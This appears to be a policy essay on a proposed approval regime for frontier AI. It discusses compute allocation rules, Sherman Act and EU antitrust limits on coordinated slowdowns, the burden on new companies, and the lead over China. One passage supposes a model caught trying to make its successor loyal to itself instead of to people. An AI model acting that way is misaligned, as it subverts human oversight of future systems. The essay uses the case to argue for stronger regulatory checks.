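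Auditors enforce the customer minimum by checking what the chips were doing. A company could get around the rule by asking a friendly customer to generate training data and send it back, or by training on customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. A company could also stockpile training data before the rule took effect. Even so, an auditor can settle most disputes by looking at records.

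Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because much research does both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the research they do under the safety minimum. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. The group would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough that it would not matter much if companies wasted all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked. However, companies may keep their best code out of research they have to publish, which would make the results less relevant to their real systems.

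A company would have 5% of its computing power left for making models more capable after reserving 70% for customers and 25% for safety. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published research would add the equivalent of another 5%. A uniform percentage favours companies with more chips, regardless of how careful they are. A company with a million chips would keep 50,000 for this work, while one with 400,000 would keep 20,000. The limit also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company used to spend half its computing power on research, 5% would match the old amount once its total had grown tenfold, which takes a little over three years if the total doubles annually.

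The age limit also treats companies equally. If A finishes its model in month 0 and B in month 4, A may use its model for AI research from month 9 and B from month 13. A cannot lose its lead to a slow assessor, but neither company can shorten the wait by showing that its model is safe. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the compute minimums while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger.

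That difference matters because the later stages are more dangerous. A constant share of computing power gains most of its extra time early, when researchers have weaker models to study and weaker AI assistants to help them. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company whose staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. The company could keep using that model within its allowance under a compute rule, but a safety-case rule would require it to withdraw the model until it had a good answer to the problem.

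Assessors who use a safety case to estimate one company's risk over the next month may ignore what happens when competitors steal or copy its new model. If models are easy to steal, it may be better for everyone to spend longer with weaker ones, even when each company's own safety case looks sound.

A law could use the simpler rules as a fallback, so that a company would have to meet the customer minimum unless it had an accepted safety case. This would restrict companies while the approval body was still hiring, and give them a commercial reason to write good cases.

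### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

Even if all the companies would gain from waiting together, agreeing to do so without a law could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint decision to stop developing products looks a lot like such an agreement.

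Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pause: companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, each give the same auditor power to stop them, or be required by law to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the voluntary version, because there is no agreement, and a serious risk in the signed one. The shared auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. He also points out that the notification, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

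Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued before the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The court called this argument a frontal assault on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

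In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on "unchecked AI progress", and acknowledged that some of this would need government support. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on press reports and the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark that the companies would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

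It is doubtful that public praise for an essay amounts to an agreement, and the plaintiffs have given only their side. But they accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. They also stress that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down, which a safety-case law would change.

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Amodei's view that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is less than a general exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said his company had been having such talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. By October the request had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress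 and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, because a private agreement to slow down could easily become one to keep prices up, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

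Officials of both parties think companies can cooperate on safety under current law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work of this kind. The division's current head has offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. The government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity also gives companies some reassurance that they can exchange technical warnings, but it doesn't clearly cover the pace of development or release dates. A March 2026 article in Lawfare suggests new guidance telling courts to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. Such guidance would help companies share a warning about a faulty monitor, but it wouldn't give them much confidence to agree on a pause.

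A legal mandate avoids most of the antitrust problem. Each company waits because the law requires it to, and decides for itself when to file and what to argue. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

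Even with that protection, two companies that secretly agreed to delay their filings would be breaking the law, and companies that used their control of a private standards body against a competitor might be too. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private association with their own supporters to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court later held that they had no immunity, even though many governments copied the association's code into law. An industry-funded approval body would need safeguards against similar tactics, and giving a public official the final say would be one.

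Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett warn that even talking about plans to pause could violate it. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, thinks companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and don't obstruct new entrants. Coordination to limit output would be much harder to defend. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but the companies would have to show that the restriction was indispensable and left real competition.

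The EU's highest court has held that the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies when a law merely encourages companies to cooperate, but not when it leaves them no freedom to act differently. A European safety-case law should therefore impose the wait itself rather than invite companies to agree on one.

### Whether approval keeps new companies out

Antitrust law doesn't stop Congress from passing a rule that benefits the largest companies. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance, and some did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his plan to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could enter the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts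 that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules.

A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good. The charge is easier to test by looking at the costs a new company would face.

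The fee for a review is probably not the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that the most thorough kind would cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million fee would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The smaller company would pay a share a hundred times as large, but 1% wouldn't put it out of business.

Delay can cost a start-up much more than the fee. A start-up that spends $40 million a month and has nothing to sell would lose $120 million during a three-month review, or 24 times the fee. An established company can earn revenue from its older models while it waits. It also has staff who have written safety cases before and know what the approval body likes. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* reports that Ferguson said in August that the cost of building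 a competitive model appeared to be falling. If so, waiting will make up a larger share of the cost of entering the market.

The usual way to protect competition is to exempt small companies. Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting companies that aren't working at the frontier, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's June framework exempts smaller companies by setting thresholds for AI revenue and research spending. Developers above those thresholds would face compulsory testing only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Digital Applied (2026), and the rule wouldn't cover businesses that build products on somebody else's model.

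These exemptions address the charge for most of the industry. They help a serious challenger less, because it may pass the $1 billion threshold for research spending before it earns anything, and would then come under the rule while still losing money. A company just below the revenue threshold would also have a reason to stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival.

Reducing the cost of review for small developers would be better than waiving it. A levy based on revenue would already spare them most of the fee, and the approval body could give them free advice before they file. A company of any size would have to submit a safety case if a short screening test found a dangerous capability.

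New companies could also benefit from the shortcut that erased A's lead. Once the approval body has accepted an argument, a newcomer can use it without spending five months on the difficult questions. Any payment to the pioneer would reduce that benefit, so Congress would have to decide how much to reward the first company and how much to help the next one. A sensible compromise would base the payment on the newcomer's sales, so that a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing at first.

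The rule would be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't recall it if someone later finds a fault. Arguments from safeguards therefore mostly fail, and a trust argument has to hold even after strangers retrain the model. The developer can still argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, or that it adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download. Alaga and Schuett want companies in their scheme to keep frontier weights private, though they consider open release valuable for the vast majority of models, which are far from the frontier.

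This would favour companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic. But developers of open models can do less to correct a mistake after release, so their disadvantage isn't good evidence of a plot against competitors. It would be good evidence if the approval body refused an open model but accepted an equally capable closed one whose weights were easy to steal.

### Whether China would catch up

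A domestic rule doesn't bind foreign companies, except perhaps when they sell in the country. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed Amodei's proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). He expects long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he says won't adopt the same constraints.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead in capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The second figure is larger because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the answers of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave them with nothing new to copy.

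A safety-case rule would slow development without necessarily stopping it. Suppose the United States leads China by six months, the middle of the group's range. If China would need 12 months to cover that distance on its own, it moves at half the current American speed. A rule that halved the American speed would then keep the lead at six months indefinitely. But China could still copy American models, so it might move at three-quarters of the current American speed instead. It would then gain a quarter of a month every month and catch up in two years.

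No American company can reliably keep its model weights from a determined foreign government. If Chinese spies can steal a new model soon after it is built, building it faster also gets it to China faster. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies could end up with a larger lead if they used a slower period to improve security. A hold point before public release would also delay when Chinese companies could start copying a model's answers.

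However, the one-year estimate is a weak basis for policy. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain how it turned a lead of four to eight months into a year, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on copying. The group also assumes that the United States could speed up again if China got too close. If officials needed three months to notice and companies needed another three to get back to full speed, half the year would be gone.

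Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears about China were exaggerated. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese companies to avoid frontier language models for fear of the Communist Party. The last expectation has held up poorly. By 2026, according to Anthropic, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot could reproduce the demonstration that led the US government to suspend Claude Fable 5.

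Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development while keeping export controls on chips. thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the danger from China is manageable.

China might also decide to regulate its own companies, because it has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Its first public reaction was discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

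The law can protect American companies from being undercut in the United States by requiring foreign developers to submit safety cases before they sell there. It can't protect them in other countries, where a customer could buy a Chinese model while the American one was still under review. It also couldn't easily stop Americans from downloading Chinese open weights. Congress could also apply the rule to American companies' training runs abroad, so that they couldn't avoid it by renting a foreign data centre.

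The AI Futures Project would let the government relax its limit on risk if China accelerated. Companies that had been refused approval would then have a reason to claim that China was about to win. The law should state in advance who measures the lead over China and how small it must become before the government can relax the limit.
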